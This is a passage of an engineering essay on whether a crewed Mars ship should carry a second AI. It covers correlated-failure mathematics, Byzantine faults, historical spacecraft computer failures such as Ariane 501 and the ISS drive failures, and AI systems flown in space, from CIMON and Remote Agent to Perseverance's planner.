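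In Smithsonian Magazine's *When We Go to Mars, Will We Have a Real-Life HAL 9000*, Frank, who works on AI for NASA's crewed missions, similarly argues that astronauts should treat the AI as one more part of the ship and remember that "sometimes your system lies to you."

### What a third AI adds

With majority voting among three AIs, the crew would not have to judge between them. If each AI is wrong in 10% of emergencies, independently of the others, at least two will be wrong in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of emergencies.

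The weak point is the assumption that the systems make mistakes independently. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) proved that even systems built by separate teams that don't talk to each other will not make independent mistakes unless every input is equally hard.

Their argument starts from all the programs that different teams might write for the same task. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the proportion of those programs that would fail on it. A program picked at random fails with a probability equal to the average of θ. Two programs picked separately both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)², so over all inputs:

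*P*(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If failures were independent, there would be only the first term. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together 26% of the time instead of 25%.

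The effect is small for the coins because the two conditions are similar. Emergencies could vary much more. Suppose that four in five are easy and every AI gets them right, while the rest are so confusing that each AI has a 50% chance of being wrong. Each AI is still wrong in 10% of emergencies. But two AIs are both wrong in a quarter of the hard ones, which is 5% of all emergencies instead of the 1% expected if their errors were independent. This is close to the result for a β of 0.5, even though no bug, power surge or other single event has disabled both systems.

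Voting would not help in this example. In a hard emergency, the chance that at least two of three AIs are wrong is 50%, the same as for one AI, so the overall failure rate stays at 10%. If hard emergencies were a little harder, and each AI had a 60% chance of being wrong, voting would raise the chance of a wrong decision to 65%.

These figures count an emergency as a failure whenever most of the AIs are wrong. That is slightly too strict, because a fault can be misdiagnosed in many ways and two mistaken AIs may not agree. The crew would then see three different answers and at least know that the diagnosis was in doubt.

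Eckhardt and Lee's main example is less gloomy. It assumes that about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and that only a tenth of programs fail on the hardest inputs. Five programs that vote then fail about 100 times less often than one, but they would fail more than 100,000 times less often if their failures were independent. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 programs, rather than the 5 needed with independent failures. Redundancy can therefore be well worth having even when the usual calculation greatly exaggerates its benefit. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) found both the benefit and the exaggeration in programs written by AI.

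The same mathematics can help in choosing a better second system. According to Ron and colleagues, Littlewood and Miller extended the analysis and argued that using different development methods may make a set of programs more reliable. If one system has difficulty θ<sub>A</sub> and the other θ<sub>B</sub>, the variance in the formula becomes the covariance of the two. The covariance is negative when the emergencies that are hard for one system tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then fails together less often than independent systems would. In the example above, two AIs with no hard emergencies in common would never both be wrong.

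### When a faulty unit sends conflicting messages

Voting also requires the working units to use the same information. A faulty unit can prevent this by sending different messages to different units. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) illustrates the problem with a story about an army outside an enemy city, some of whose generals may be traitors. The traitors represent faulty computers, which can send conflicting messages through malfunction alone.

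A commander orders one of two lieutenants to attack, but the other lieutenant reports that the order was to retreat. The first lieutenant can't tell whether the commander gave conflicting orders or the second lieutenant is lying, because the messages are the same in both cases. When one of only three generals may be disloyal, no procedure can guarantee that the loyal ones will act together and obey a loyal commander.

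Lamport and colleagues proved that tolerating *f* such faulty units takes at least 3*f* + 1 units in all, so four for one fault and seven for two. Signed messages remove this limit. If nobody can forge the commander's signature, the second lieutenant cannot invent an order to retreat, and the lieutenants can compare the orders they received to see whether the commander signed conflicting ones.

To survive one failure, a ship needs two units if the failed unit goes silent, three if it may give a wrong answer to a vote, and four if it may send conflicting unsigned messages. Fail-silent computers such as Orion's are designed for the first case, which needs the fewest units but does not cover wrong diagnoses.

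The requirement for four units matters most for computers that control equipment directly. If two AIs only advise the crew, the astronauts can read both screens and compare the underlying data. Lamport and colleagues point out that even a perfect solution to the generals' problem would only ensure that all the working units used the same reading, so in 2015 any number of AIs could have agreed on the false tank level.

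### Five ways to arrange a backup

Designers could combine an onboard AI with a second system in at least five ways, which differ in what happens when the main AI stops working and when it is wrong.

| Arrangement | If the main AI stops | If the main AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A cold spare, which stays off until the crew need it | The spare starts up and takes over | No warning |
| Two AIs running in parallel | The other carries on at once | The two disagree, unless both are wrong |
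| One AI proposes and another checks | The checker may not be able to take over | The checker may reject the proposal |
| One AI aboard and a frozen copy on Earth | Help arrives only after the communication delay | Engineers can investigate the mistake |
| An AI and a simpler physics-based program | The program does part of the job | The two disagree, if the program covers the fault |

The cold spare is best protected from accidents. Jones (2012), in *Common Cause Failures and Ultra Reliability*, distinguishes single external events, which can damage all running units, from design defects, which can make units fail in the same way at different times. A stored spare survives a power surge that destroys two running computers, but it can still fail from a defect in its own design. While it is off, it also cannot provide a second answer to compare with the running AI's.

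For hardware, spare parts may be better than a whole spare computer. Jones shows that if one system fails with probability *F*, two complete systems both fail with probability *F*², but if the crew can replace any of *N* equally reliable components, two sets of components fail with probability *F*²/*N*. With *F* at 10% and ten components, the probability of failure falls from 1% to 0.1%. The formula leaves out failures with a common cause and assumes that the astronauts can find and replace the broken part, possibly without an AI to help them.

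Running two AIs in parallel makes the changeover quicker and lets the crew compare the two diagnoses from the first alarm. It also uses about twice the power and exposes both computers to the same accidents. Separate rooms, power supplies and cooling would reduce that risk, but both AIs would probably still rely on the same sensors.

A checker can be less capable than the proposer, because checking a plan is often easier than making one. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method from software engineering, the recovery block, in which the computer turns to an alternative program if the first one's result fails a test. Aboard the ship, the test might be whether a proposed cooling plan keeps every temperature within limits. The checker would be less useful if it accepted the proposer's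 diagnosis without question, because a plan can be a good one for the wrong fault.

A copy on Earth would mainly help engineers find out what went wrong. They would freeze the copy so that it matched the AI aboard, then feed it the same telemetry. If it made the same mistake, the fault would probably lie in the shared software or the data. If it did not, they would look for damaged hardware or another difference between the two.

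HAL's twin shows how the last possibility might arise. In the film, HAL knew the secret purpose of the mission and the astronauts who were awake did not, an unusual position that a copy on Earth might not share. A real copy could differ from the ship's AI for more ordinary reasons, such as a missed update or notes that the crew had added. The space station's life-support systems had no identical copies on Earth, and Jones reports that finding and correcting their faults was difficult.

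The physics-based program differs most from the AI, so it is the best candidate for exposing a wrong diagnosis. It would calculate how temperatures, pressures and flows should change under each possible fault, without using the AI's training data. In 2015, a model of the cabin air might have shown that closing the ventilation would raise the pressure even without a leak. But the program could only cover faults that its engineers had modelled, and a false sensor reading could mislead it as easily as it could mislead the AI.

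A ship could combine a cold spare, a small physics-based program and a copy on Earth. These would protect against different failures, and together they might need less power than two large AIs running all the time.

### Faults and false alarms from the second system

Jones warns that automatic redundancy adds sensors, controllers and software that can fail in poorly understood ways, and that NASA's rules requiring systems to survive one or two failures can therefore increase risk. For example, a fault in the mechanism that switches from one AI to the other could disable both.

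This objection is sound, but such faults would have to be common to cancel the benefit of a second AI. At a β of 0.1, a second AI cuts the chance of losing all AI from 10% to 1.8%. The pair would be worse than one AI only if the switch disabled both in more than 8% of missions, which is nearly as often as a single AI fails. At a β of 0.5, the limit falls to about 5%. A manual switch would probably stay well below both limits.

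False alarms are a stronger objection to carrying two AIs. Suppose that each AI wrongly reports an emergency on 1 day in 100. Over 1,000 days, one AI would give the crew about 10 false alarms, and two would give them about 20 if either could sound the alarm. Tired astronauts might start ignoring alarms from both.

If their mistakes were independent, requiring both AIs to agree would almost eliminate false alarms, but the crew would miss any real emergency that either AI missed. If each AI misses 10% of emergencies, the pair misses 19% under this rule and only 1% if either may sound the alarm. The ship could use different rules for different actions. One AI's warning could be enough to make the crew check a reading, while an irreversible action could require both AIs to agree.

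Requiring two AIs to agree could help with the ammonia leak that leaves the whole crew unconscious, where only 1 in 11 diagnoses by a single AI would be right. A real leak would happen in 1 of every 1,000 missions. If the two AIs made independent mistakes, both would falsely diagnose a leak in only 1 of every 10,000 missions, so 10 out of 11 joint diagnoses would be right. If half of the false diagnoses had a common cause, only 1 in 6 joint diagnoses would be right. That is still above the 10% at which dumping the ammonia becomes the safer choice, but five of every six dumps would be mistakes. These figures assume that both AIs always recognise a real leak.

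The money for a second AI could instead go into improving the first. Jones quotes a rule of thumb that halving a system's failure rate costs as much as developing it did originally. By that rule, spending the cost of a second, separately developed AI on the first would cut its failure rate from 10% to 5%. A pair with a β of 0.5 would fail in 5.3% of missions, so the crew would be about equally safe either way, and the single AI would be lighter. With a β of 0.1, the pair would fail in only 1.8% of missions. It would then be much better value, because getting a single AI down to that rate would cost about two and a half times as much as its original development.

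## How redundant computers have performed in spacecraft

Crewed spacecraft have carried backup computers for more than 40 years. Their record is relevant to the second premise, that a second system would seldom fail at the same time as the first. These are conventional computers running fixed code, so the record shows how hardware, power supplies and shared software fail in flight, but not how often two AIs would misread the same emergency. It also can't be used to estimate β, the share of failures with a common cause, because investigators write long reports about failures, while backups that work get little attention.

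### Orion's four computers and a fifth

NASA's Orion capsule carried four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026 on the Artemis II mission. Its main flight computers run over 750,000 lines of code that operate everything from the engines to the temperature control, according to NASA's *Avionics and Software*.

Four identical modules run this software in parallel, and any one of them can fly the capsule alone. Each module has two processors that run the same program on the same data, and it continually compares their results. If the results differ, because of a hardware fault or radiation, the module does four things within 22 seconds:

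1. It stops all output.
2. It resets itself.
3. It reads data from the other modules to find out where the capsule is and what is happening.
4. It rejoins them in controlling the capsule.

The four modules allow Orion to keep firing its thrusters while it crosses the Van Allen belts, zones of intense radiation around Earth. If the radiation made each module reset once a day, a rate invented for illustration, each would be out of action for 22 of every 86,400 seconds, or about 1/3,900 of the time. If the resets were independent, all four would be out together about one 240-trillionth of the time. Random upsets are therefore a small risk for Orion compared with any cause that affects several modules at once.

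Each Orion module checks only itself, and the modules do not vote. NASA does use majority voting in the Space Launch System, the rocket that launches Orion, as Hodson explains in *There's A Traitor Among Us*. Orion takes its commands from the highest-priority module that has not gone silent, according to Kugler (2026) in *Artemis II's Fault-Tolerant Computer*. Lockheed Martin, which built the capsule, gives a slightly different rule in *Backup Systems are Crucial to a Safe and Successful Orion Mission*, where the first command to arrive takes effect. Under either rule, the capsule needs only one working module.

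A voting system needs seven units to tolerate three faults at once, so that four good units can outvote three bad ones. Orion needs four modules, and could lose three within 22 seconds and continue on the last, according to A Learning Day's *Artemis II fault tolerance* (2026). The four modules contain eight processors, so this design doesn't save any. Its main advantage is simplicity, since nothing has to collect the modules' answers and find a majority.

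These comparisons cannot expose a mistake in the program that all eight processors run. Orion therefore carries a fifth computer with different hardware, a different operating system and simpler flight software that Kugler describes as independently developed. It stays switched on and would take over if all four modules failed during any phase of orbit or descent. NASA expects that it could then complete a re-entry or a critical engine burn.

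If the four modules kept sending the same wrong command instead of going silent, the backup might not take over automatically. The astronauts would probably have to notice the error and switch to manual control, which they can do at any time. The crew would face the same problem if an AI gave a wrong answer with high confidence.

### The Space Shuttle's backup and the 1981 delay

The Space Shuttle had four primary computers running the same software and a fifth running a separate backup program. All five were IBM AP-101s, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on April 10th*. A design flaw in that machine could have disabled the backup along with the primaries.

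NASA planned the first Shuttle launch for 10 April 1981. At the 20-minute mark in the countdown, controllers switched the computers to launch mode, and the backup could not communicate with two of the four primaries. NASA's *40 Years Ago* recounts that engineers at first suspected the backup. They returned all five computers to the previous mode, which worked, but the fault came back when they tried launch mode again. The two astronauts left the cockpit after nearly six hours.

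The fault was in the primary system. In *STS-1 Failure to Sync*, Garman traces it to a seemingly unrelated software change a year earlier. The change created a 1 in 67 chance that some of the primary system's repeating tasks would run one cycle late after power-up. This happened when engineers turned on the first primary computer, about 30 hours before launch.

The primaries worked properly despite the delay, which NASA puts at 40 milliseconds. But the backup's software treated the late data as a sign that the primary system had failed. It stopped processing that data to avoid contaminating its own, and waited for the crew to hand over control. Garman reports that powering up the computers again fixed the problem, although according to NASA's history a software update did. On 12 April, all five computers synchronised as planned and the Shuttle launched.

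The backup ran different software so that it could keep working if the primaries shared an error, but that software made different assumptions about timing, which led to a false alarm. This caused a two-day delay on the ground, where engineers who knew both systems could meet in person and talk through the symptoms. On the way to Mars, a crew with this fault would have had four working primaries but no backup they could trust until somebody found the cause.

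The fault had a 1 in 67 chance of appearing each time the system started, so testers who started it 50 times would have had a 47% chance of never seeing it.

### Two identical units on Ariane 501

The first flight of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket, an uncrewed launch on 4 June 1996, shows how identical units can fail together. Two inertial reference units with the same hardware and software measured the rocket's orientation and motion, one active and the other in reserve. About 30 seconds after liftoff, the reserve unit shut down. The active unit shut down 0.05 seconds later, and the rocket veered off course and broke up.

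*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the report of the official inquiry, traced the shared cause to a program that aligned the instruments before launch. The program served no purpose after liftoff but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. Engineers had carried it over from Ariane 4, where it allowed a quick restart if the countdown stopped at the last moment. Ariane 4 had used this feature once, in 1989.

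The program converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the number soon exceeded the limit. Engineers had found seven numbers that could cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected because they believed those numbers could not grow too large, and because they wanted to keep the processor's workload under 80%.

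Each unit detected the error and, as its specification required, shut down its processor. Shutting down would have been sensible after a random hardware fault, because the other unit would probably still have been working. Lions criticises the Ariane programme for planning only for such faults, and argues that engineers should assume software is faulty until the best available methods show it is correct.

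As the active unit shut down, it sent diagnostic data that the rocket's main computer interpreted as flight data. The computer then swivelled the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened.

Ariane's units could not restart in flight because recalculating the rocket's orientation was too difficult. An Orion module can restart because the other modules supply that information. But if one software error stopped all four Orion modules at once, none could recover this way, and the capsule would depend on its backup.

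A dissimilar backup would probably have saved Ariane 501. A reserve unit whose software handled the number differently would have kept running, and the main computer would have switched to it. But a separate team could have made the same mistake, because the specification for the units left out Ariane 5's trajectory. Engineers also had cheaper options, such as switching off the alignment program at liftoff or testing the units with simulated data from the planned trajectory. They did simulate the whole flight, but with software models in place of the real units.

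Lions also recommends that sensors should never stop sending their best estimates. This conflicts with fail-silent design, and the better choice depends on whether another source of data is still working. If one onboard AI had already stopped, a doubtful diagnosis from the other might be better than none, as long as the crew knew it was doubtful.

### Three command computers on the space station

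The American part of the International Space Station has three identical command computers. One is in control, a second runs as a warm backup, and the third is normally off, according to Fletcher and Alena in *A Scalable, Out-of-Band Diagnostics Architecture for International Space Station Systems Support*.

On 24 April 2001, while the Shuttle Endeavour was docked, the first computer lost access to its hard drive. The second took over automatically, and the crew went to sleep. Eight hours later, the second computer began having trouble with its own drive. Controllers switched to the third, which did not work properly either.

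Houston then lost all telemetry from the station and could talk to its crew only through Endeavour, according to *Computer problems overcome during STS-100* (Burt, 2001). To find out whether the third computer was still carrying out commands, controllers commanded it to turn off a light in the Destiny laboratory. The crew saw the light go out, so the computer was working but not sending data back. Before the crew slept, they pointed a television camera at the light so that controllers could continue the tests overnight.

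Controllers got the second computer running again, but it failed when the crew tried to reconnect an antenna. For the first time, the station had no working command computer. Two computers in another module, Unity, then ran an emergency program called Mighty Mouse. The second command computer recovered after the command computers' power went off and on again.

The drives in the first and third computers had stopped spinning, and engineers thought the second had a known, less serious problem (Harwood, 2001, *Unlikely failures triggered computer shutdowns*). NASA blamed a design error in the mechanism that parks the drive's heads (Cole, 2001, *Space*), but the source is a one-sentence news item, so this cause is less certain than Ariane's. Aviation Week's *STATION'S WARPED DRIVES* also reports that engineers learned why the two drives failed almost together, and that the other computer had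 a different problem.

Standby did not protect the third computer, because its drive had the same design as the first one's. A backup with a different kind of memory would very likely have helped. *International Space Station Program Status* (Castle, 2001) lists two solid-state memory units, which have no moving parts, as cargo for a Shuttle flight that August. NASA later replaced the spinning drives with solid-state memory. Mighty Mouse was also a dissimilar backup of a sort. It could help restart the command computers, though it could not do their whole job.

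Identical hardware helped with the repairs. The crew replaced the first computer with one that normally served experiments, and built a replacement for the third from components already on board. A Mars ship carrying two AIs on different types of computer would need separate spares for each, and the crew could not take parts from one to repair the other.

The recovery also took a lot of help from Earth. Specialists from the computers' manufacturer flew to Houston, teams worked around the clock to load software into the replacements, and a cargo ship delivered a new hard drive on 22 May. A Mars crew would have no such delivery, and advice from Earth would reach them late.

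### One wire to three computers

On 13 June 2007, all three computers that controlled the International Space Station's orientation from its Russian segment shut down, and the segment's atmosphere control system stopped too. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Space Station* (2007), which draws on internal NASA reports, Russian officials first blamed poor-quality power from a new American solar wing. Another theory was that the station had become electrically charged.

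The crew suspected a power-monitoring device and used jumper cables to bypass it on two of the computers. By 19 June the computers seemed to be working normally, but nobody knew why the cables had helped. In the following weeks, the cosmonauts took the equipment apart and found wet, corroded connector pins. The water had apparently come from a malfunctioning dehumidifier nearby.

The device was meant to protect the computers by switching them off during a power surge, using a single "power off" line that ran to all three. Corrosion short-circuited that line and switched off all three computers without a surge, so the shared cause was the safety device rather than anything in the computers.

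A fourth computer with different hardware and software would have needed its own power control, or the same line could have switched it off. The station stayed steady because gyroscopes in the American segment and the thrusters of a docked Shuttle could also control its orientation, according to Route Fifty's *NASA helps review space station failure* (2007).

This kind of weakness is easy to overlook. Inspectors found backup wires on the Shuttle Columbia running in the same bundle as the wires they were meant to back up. On a Mars ship, the crew would need a way to switch off either AI, but a single switch for both would repeat the weakness of the Russian design.

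James Oberg, who wrote the IEEE Spectrum article after 22 years in Mission Control, thinks the 2007 failure would probably have been fatal on the way to Mars. That would depend on how long the ship could function without the computers. But the crew found the jumper-cable fix before anyone had identified the real cause, which suggests that a crew with good tools and some freedom to experiment could recover from a fault they did not understand.

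### When an identical spare worked

Identical spares have also worked as intended. In July 1999, an electrical fault about five seconds after Columbia's launch knocked out one of the two control computers on each of two main engines. The second computer on each engine kept it running, and the crew avoided a dangerous abort. On the space station, one command computer later failed, cutting off communications until a backup restored them after about an hour. *Space Station Computer Failure Knocks Out Communications Briefly* reports that the glitch occurred four times, so switching computers restored service but did not fix the fault.

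NASA's Curiosity rover has two identical main computers and uses one at a time. In February 2013, controllers switched it to the second computer because the first had corrupted memory, and the rover continued its mission. An identical spare is most useful for faults like this one, which are confined to one computer. The rover could also wait safely on the ground while its controllers worked.

A spare computer protects less reliably against a software fault. In 2004, a design error in file-system software disabled the Spirit rover. Reeves and Neilson report that engineers spent 11 Martian days on diagnosis before the rover was back to normal. A second computer with the same software would have had the same error, though perhaps not the conditions that triggered it.

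### Command and monitor channels in airliners

The nearest working example of one system checking another is on airliners. Each main flight control computer on an Airbus airliner has two channels. The command channel calculates how far to move a control surface, such as the elevator on the tail, and the monitor channel makes its own calculation. If the results differ by more than a set amount for longer than a set time, the computer disconnects itself and another computer takes over. The channels run different programs, so one programming error is less likely to affect both.

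Orion can use a stricter test because each pair of processors runs the same program. The capsule also synchronizes its modules by scheduling network messages and computing tasks at fixed times. All four modules therefore receive identical inputs and produce identical outputs, according to daily.dev, so even a tiny difference means something is wrong.

Two different programs seldom agree to the last digit, so airliner designers have to choose how much difference to allow. If they allow too little, healthy computers disconnect, and if they allow too much, real faults go unnoticed. The Shuttle's backup was too strict in 1981, when it rejected data from a primary system that was late but working.

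### Why a mismatch between two AIs means less

All of these computers run fixed code on matched inputs. Engineers can define exactly what a match is, and a mismatch means that a part has failed, an input has been lost or misdirected, or the computers are out of sync. Two onboard AIs could give different answers to the same telemetry even when both were working well. One might report a jammed valve and the other "restricted coolant flow, probably at the valve", or both might list the same three causes in a different order.

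| Pair | What the two have in common | What counts as a match | After a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two processors in an Orion module | Program and inputs | Identical results | The module goes silent |
| Command and monitor channels | The task, but not the program | Results within a set tolerance | Another computer takes over |
| Two different AIs | The task, and perhaps some training data | No exact standard | The crew have to judge |

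A language model can answer the same question differently each time, because the software usually chooses each word partly at random. Engineers can remove most of this randomness. They could then run two copies of the same model and compare their outputs, much as Orion compares its processors. This would help detect a damaged processor, but not a wrong diagnosis that both copies share.

False mismatches, where both answers are right but appear to differ, could be common with two different models. Suppose again that each AI misdiagnoses 10% of emergencies, independently of the other. Exactly one would be wrong in 18% of emergencies, and both would be right in 81%. If the answers appeared to differ in a fifth of the emergencies that both got right, the crew would see false mismatches in another 16% of emergencies. Nearly half of the mismatches they saw would then be false.

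Designers could reduce this problem by having each AI choose a cause and a next step from the same fixed lists, instead of comparing the AIs' full answers. If the two chose different causes but the same next step, such as checking the valve, the crew could take that step before deciding which AI to believe. For a fault missing from the lists, each AI could instead predict a few measurements, such as the coolant temperature in ten minutes. The ship could compare those predictions within a tolerance, as an airliner does.

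## AI that has flown in space and the hardware it needs

AI's flight record is shorter than that of backup computers but more relevant to the first premise, that one AI may fail when the crew need it. Most of the software only gave advice or arranged tasks that people had chosen. A few programs have controlled a spacecraft for short periods, and one company plans to have its AI run a whole mission.

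| Software | What it can decide | Crew aboard |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants on space stations | How to answer an astronaut's question | Yes |
| Claude, planning drives for a Mars rover (2025) | A route, which engineers then check | No |
| Perseverance's On Board Planner (since 2023) | When to carry out tasks that people have chosen | No |
| A US Air Force neural network (2026) | Which way a satellite points | No |
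| Remote Agent on Deep Space 1 (1999) | The plan, its execution and the response to faults | No |
| Solo on Autonomy-1 (planned for 2027) | What the craft does after leaving its rocket | No |

### Assistants that only answer

CIMON, a floating robot with a face on a screen, began working with the astronaut Alexander Gerst on the International Space Station in 2018. Airbus and IBM built it for the German space agency. It relied on computers on Earth to interpret speech, so it would be nearly useless at Mars. In an early demonstration, CIMON stayed in its music mode after Gerst told it to stop. The mistake was harmless because the robot controlled only its own movements.

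Later assistants need no link to Earth. The American contractor Booz Allen Hamilton ran a language model on a computer aboard the station in 2024, and a version of Meta's open-weight model Llama in 2025. These were meant to let astronauts search technical documents when they could not reach the ground. China installed an assistant named Wukong AI on its Tiangong station in July 2025. One part runs aboard and answers the crew's questions, and another on the ground does deeper analysis.

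According to their developers, these assistants cannot send commands to the station, unlike METIS, which would eventually execute its own plans. The flights show that a language model can work aboard a station by itself. They are weak evidence of how one would perform in an emergency, because finding the right page of a manual is much easier than diagnosing a fault the manual does not cover.

### A route that engineers checked

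Engineers at JPL used Claude, a general-purpose AI model made by Anthropic, to plan two drives for the Perseverance rover in December 2025. Claude ran on Earth. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describe the process:

1. The engineers gave Claude data and lessons from years of driving the rover.
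2. Claude studied images and slope data from orbit and picked out hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples.
3. It joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised its own work and revised it. It then wrote the commands in the rover's own programming language.
4. The engineers ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked over 500,000 telemetry variables.
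5. They also reviewed the route themselves and made small changes before sending it to Mars.

The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later. According to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026), it had driven over 45 kilometres by October 2026. The two drives, which Claude planned, make up about 1% of that distance. The engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve the time it takes to plan a route.

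One correction by the rover's drivers is relevant to paired systems. Claude had seen only orbital images. Images from the ground showed sand ripples more clearly on either side of a narrow corridor, so the drivers divided the route there more finely. Sand can permanently trap a rover, as it did Spirit in 2009. A second AI using the same orbital images might well have planned that stretch too coarsely too, even if a different company had built it. Giving a second AI different data could therefore help more than giving it a different design.

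In the minutes after an alarm, a Mars crew would seldom have a digital twin of the ship and a team of specialists to run it.

### A planner that reschedules the day

For more than two years after Perseverance landed in February 2021, people on Earth fixed the time of each of its activities in advance. They had to allow extra time for delays, so the rover often sat idle when a task finished early. On 5 October 2023, the mission began using the On Board Planner, software that lets the rover reschedule activities itself. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) explain in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* that the planner takes account of current conditions on Mars and how long each activity actually takes. If a task scheduled for an hour takes 40 minutes, the planner can start another task 20 minutes early.

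People still choose the tasks and set the conditions for each, such as how much energy must remain in the battery. Within those limits, the planner has raised the rover's scientific productivity by more than 10%, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026). Two decades earlier, NASA gave similar authority to software on the Earth Observing-1 satellite. When that software detected a flood or a volcanic eruption, it could point the camera at the same place on a later pass.

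The planner has now run for over three years, about the length of a crewed Mars mission. This is encouraging for routine scheduling, which would take up much of an onboard AI's time. But the planner's productivity doesn't show that it would be safe with a crew aboard, because when it makes a poor choice, the rover usually loses only some science.

### A neural network that pointed a satellite

Perseverance's planner uses rules and models that engineers wrote. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2026) reports using a neural network that learned by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning, to control which way a small satellite pointed. Its engineers sent the trained network to the satellite, which was already in orbit. The network then worked without human intervention and steered the satellite to its objective within a single orbit.

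The flight also carried two safety systems. A watchdog checked for situations that engineers had not verified, in which a backup should take over. Guardrails checked the satellite's state and the network's outputs against fixed safety limits. Both ran in shadow mode, so the flight recorded what they would have done, but neither could override the neural network while it had control.

A crewed ship would need those limits to work from the start. In *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, Shojaei (2026) proposes a design in which a small AI model turns ordinary language into a formal plan and a verified "shield" limits what the learned software can do. Shojaei reasons that rules are easier to certify but brittle, while learned software is more capable but hard to verify. The design, a version of the arrangement in which one system proposes and another checks, has not flown.

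### Remote Agent's deadlock

In May 1999, NASA let a program called Remote Agent run Deep Space 1, an uncrewed probe with an experimental ion engine. Controllers gave it goals instead of a list of commands. One part of the program made a plan, a second carried it out, and a third diagnosed failures by comparing readings with a model of the craft. Conventional fault protection stayed in place underneath, and controllers could switch Remote Agent off with a single command.

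The first run was to last two days. On the second day, controllers saw that the engine was still firing after Remote Agent should have turned it off. The part that carried out plans had frozen because of a fault in the timing between two tasks:

1. The first task checked whether an event had happened. It had not, so the task prepared to go to sleep until a signal woke it.
2. Before it fell asleep, the computer switched to the second task.
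3. The second task recorded the event and sent the wake-up signal, which had no effect because the first task was still awake.
4. The first task then went to sleep and waited for a signal that it had already missed.

Programmers can prevent this with a critical section, a stretch of code that other tasks may not interrupt, but the programmers of this software had left one out. The mistake mattered only if the computer switched tasks in the brief gap between the check and the sleep, which had not happened in ground tests.

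Another kind of test might have caught the fault. Two years earlier, NASA computer scientists had analysed part of the same program with a model checker, a tool that works through the possible orders of events rather than only those that happen to occur in a test run. They found five errors, one of them very similar to the fault that later appeared in flight. But the in-flight fault was in code they had not analysed.

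Remote Agent ran again for six hours on 21 May and completed the remaining tests. Engineers simulated three failures, and it handled all three. It reactivated an electronics unit that had stopped responding, ignored a sensor giving false readings, and changed how it steered when a thruster appeared to be stuck off. The sensor failure most resembles the ammonia alarm of 2015, though it was an easier problem because the engineers had planned it.

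An identical copy of Remote Agent would probably have survived the deadlock, as long as the two were not running in exact step, because the bug was of a type that usually does not recur when a program tries again.

A fail-silent system can still leave a dangerous action running, though. When Remote Agent froze, it sent no wrong command, but it also failed to send the command that would have stopped the engine. Similarly, an onboard AI that froze after opening a coolant valve would leave the valve open. A ship can guard against this by setting a time limit on every action the AI starts, so that fixed code ends the action unless the AI renews it.

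### Solo, first in the shadows

AstroForge, an American company that wants to mine asteroids, plans to give its AI more authority than any of these programs have had. Its model, Solo, would run a spacecraft named Autonomy-1 in 2027. The company says that after the craft separates from its rocket, it will complete its mission "without a single command from the ground" (Wall, 2026: *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*).

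Clubic's *Un vaisseau spatial piloté par une IA* reports that Solo monitors about 2,500 sensors, looks for anomalies and decides what to do next. It works on top of AstroForge's conventional flight software, which follows fixed, physics-based rules. Autonomy-1 will carry a NASA instrument for studying the Sun and will fly on the first launch of Stoke Space's Nova rocket. AstroForge's previous spacecraft, Odin, failed in February 2025.

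Before that, the company plans to test Solo in shadow mode on DeepSpace-2, a 200-kilogram craft bound for a metallic asteroid. Solo will analyse live data and propose decisions while engineers keep control. Gialich, in *We Built the Spacecraft*, gave the fourth quarter of 2026 as the launch date. However, DeepSpace-2 is due to share a rocket with IM-3, a Moon lander. Foust (2026), in *Dodging bullets and firing blanks*, reports that IM-3 has slipped into 2027, and Jspace News' *Griffin-1 and the Moon landers lined up to launch next* (2026) gives early 2027 as the target. Unless DeepSpace-2 moves to another rocket, its shadow test will slip too. If Autonomy-1 stays on schedule, the company may have little time between the two flights to learn from the first.

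Shadow mode is a sensible first step because a bad decision does no harm, but it tests single decisions better than long chains of them. If Solo proposes closing a valve and the engineers leave it open, the next readings come from a craft with an open valve. Nobody finds out what closing it would have done or how well Solo would have dealt with the consequences.

### What radiation does to an AI

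The hardware can fail as well as the software. Outside Earth's magnetic field, a Mars ship would fly through a steady stream of fast atomic nuclei from beyond the solar system, with occasional bursts of protons from the Sun. A particle that hits a chip can flip a bit, turning a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. It can also cause a latch-up, a short circuit inside the chip that may destroy it unless the ship cuts the power quickly. The accumulated dose also wears chips out over the years.

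In ordinary code, a flipped bit often makes a program crash or produce an impossible value, which FDIR can detect. A neural network consists mostly of weights, the numbers it learned in training, and it normally keeps running when one of them changes. The harm depends on which bit flips. Computers often store a weight in 32 bits, some for its digits and some for its scale. If the weight is 0.5, flipping the last bit of the digits changes it by about 0.00000006, but flipping the highest bit of the scale turns it into 1.7 × 10<sup>38</sup>, which can outweigh every other number in the calculation. Engineers can limit the damage by storing weights as 8-bit whole numbers, which have a narrow range.

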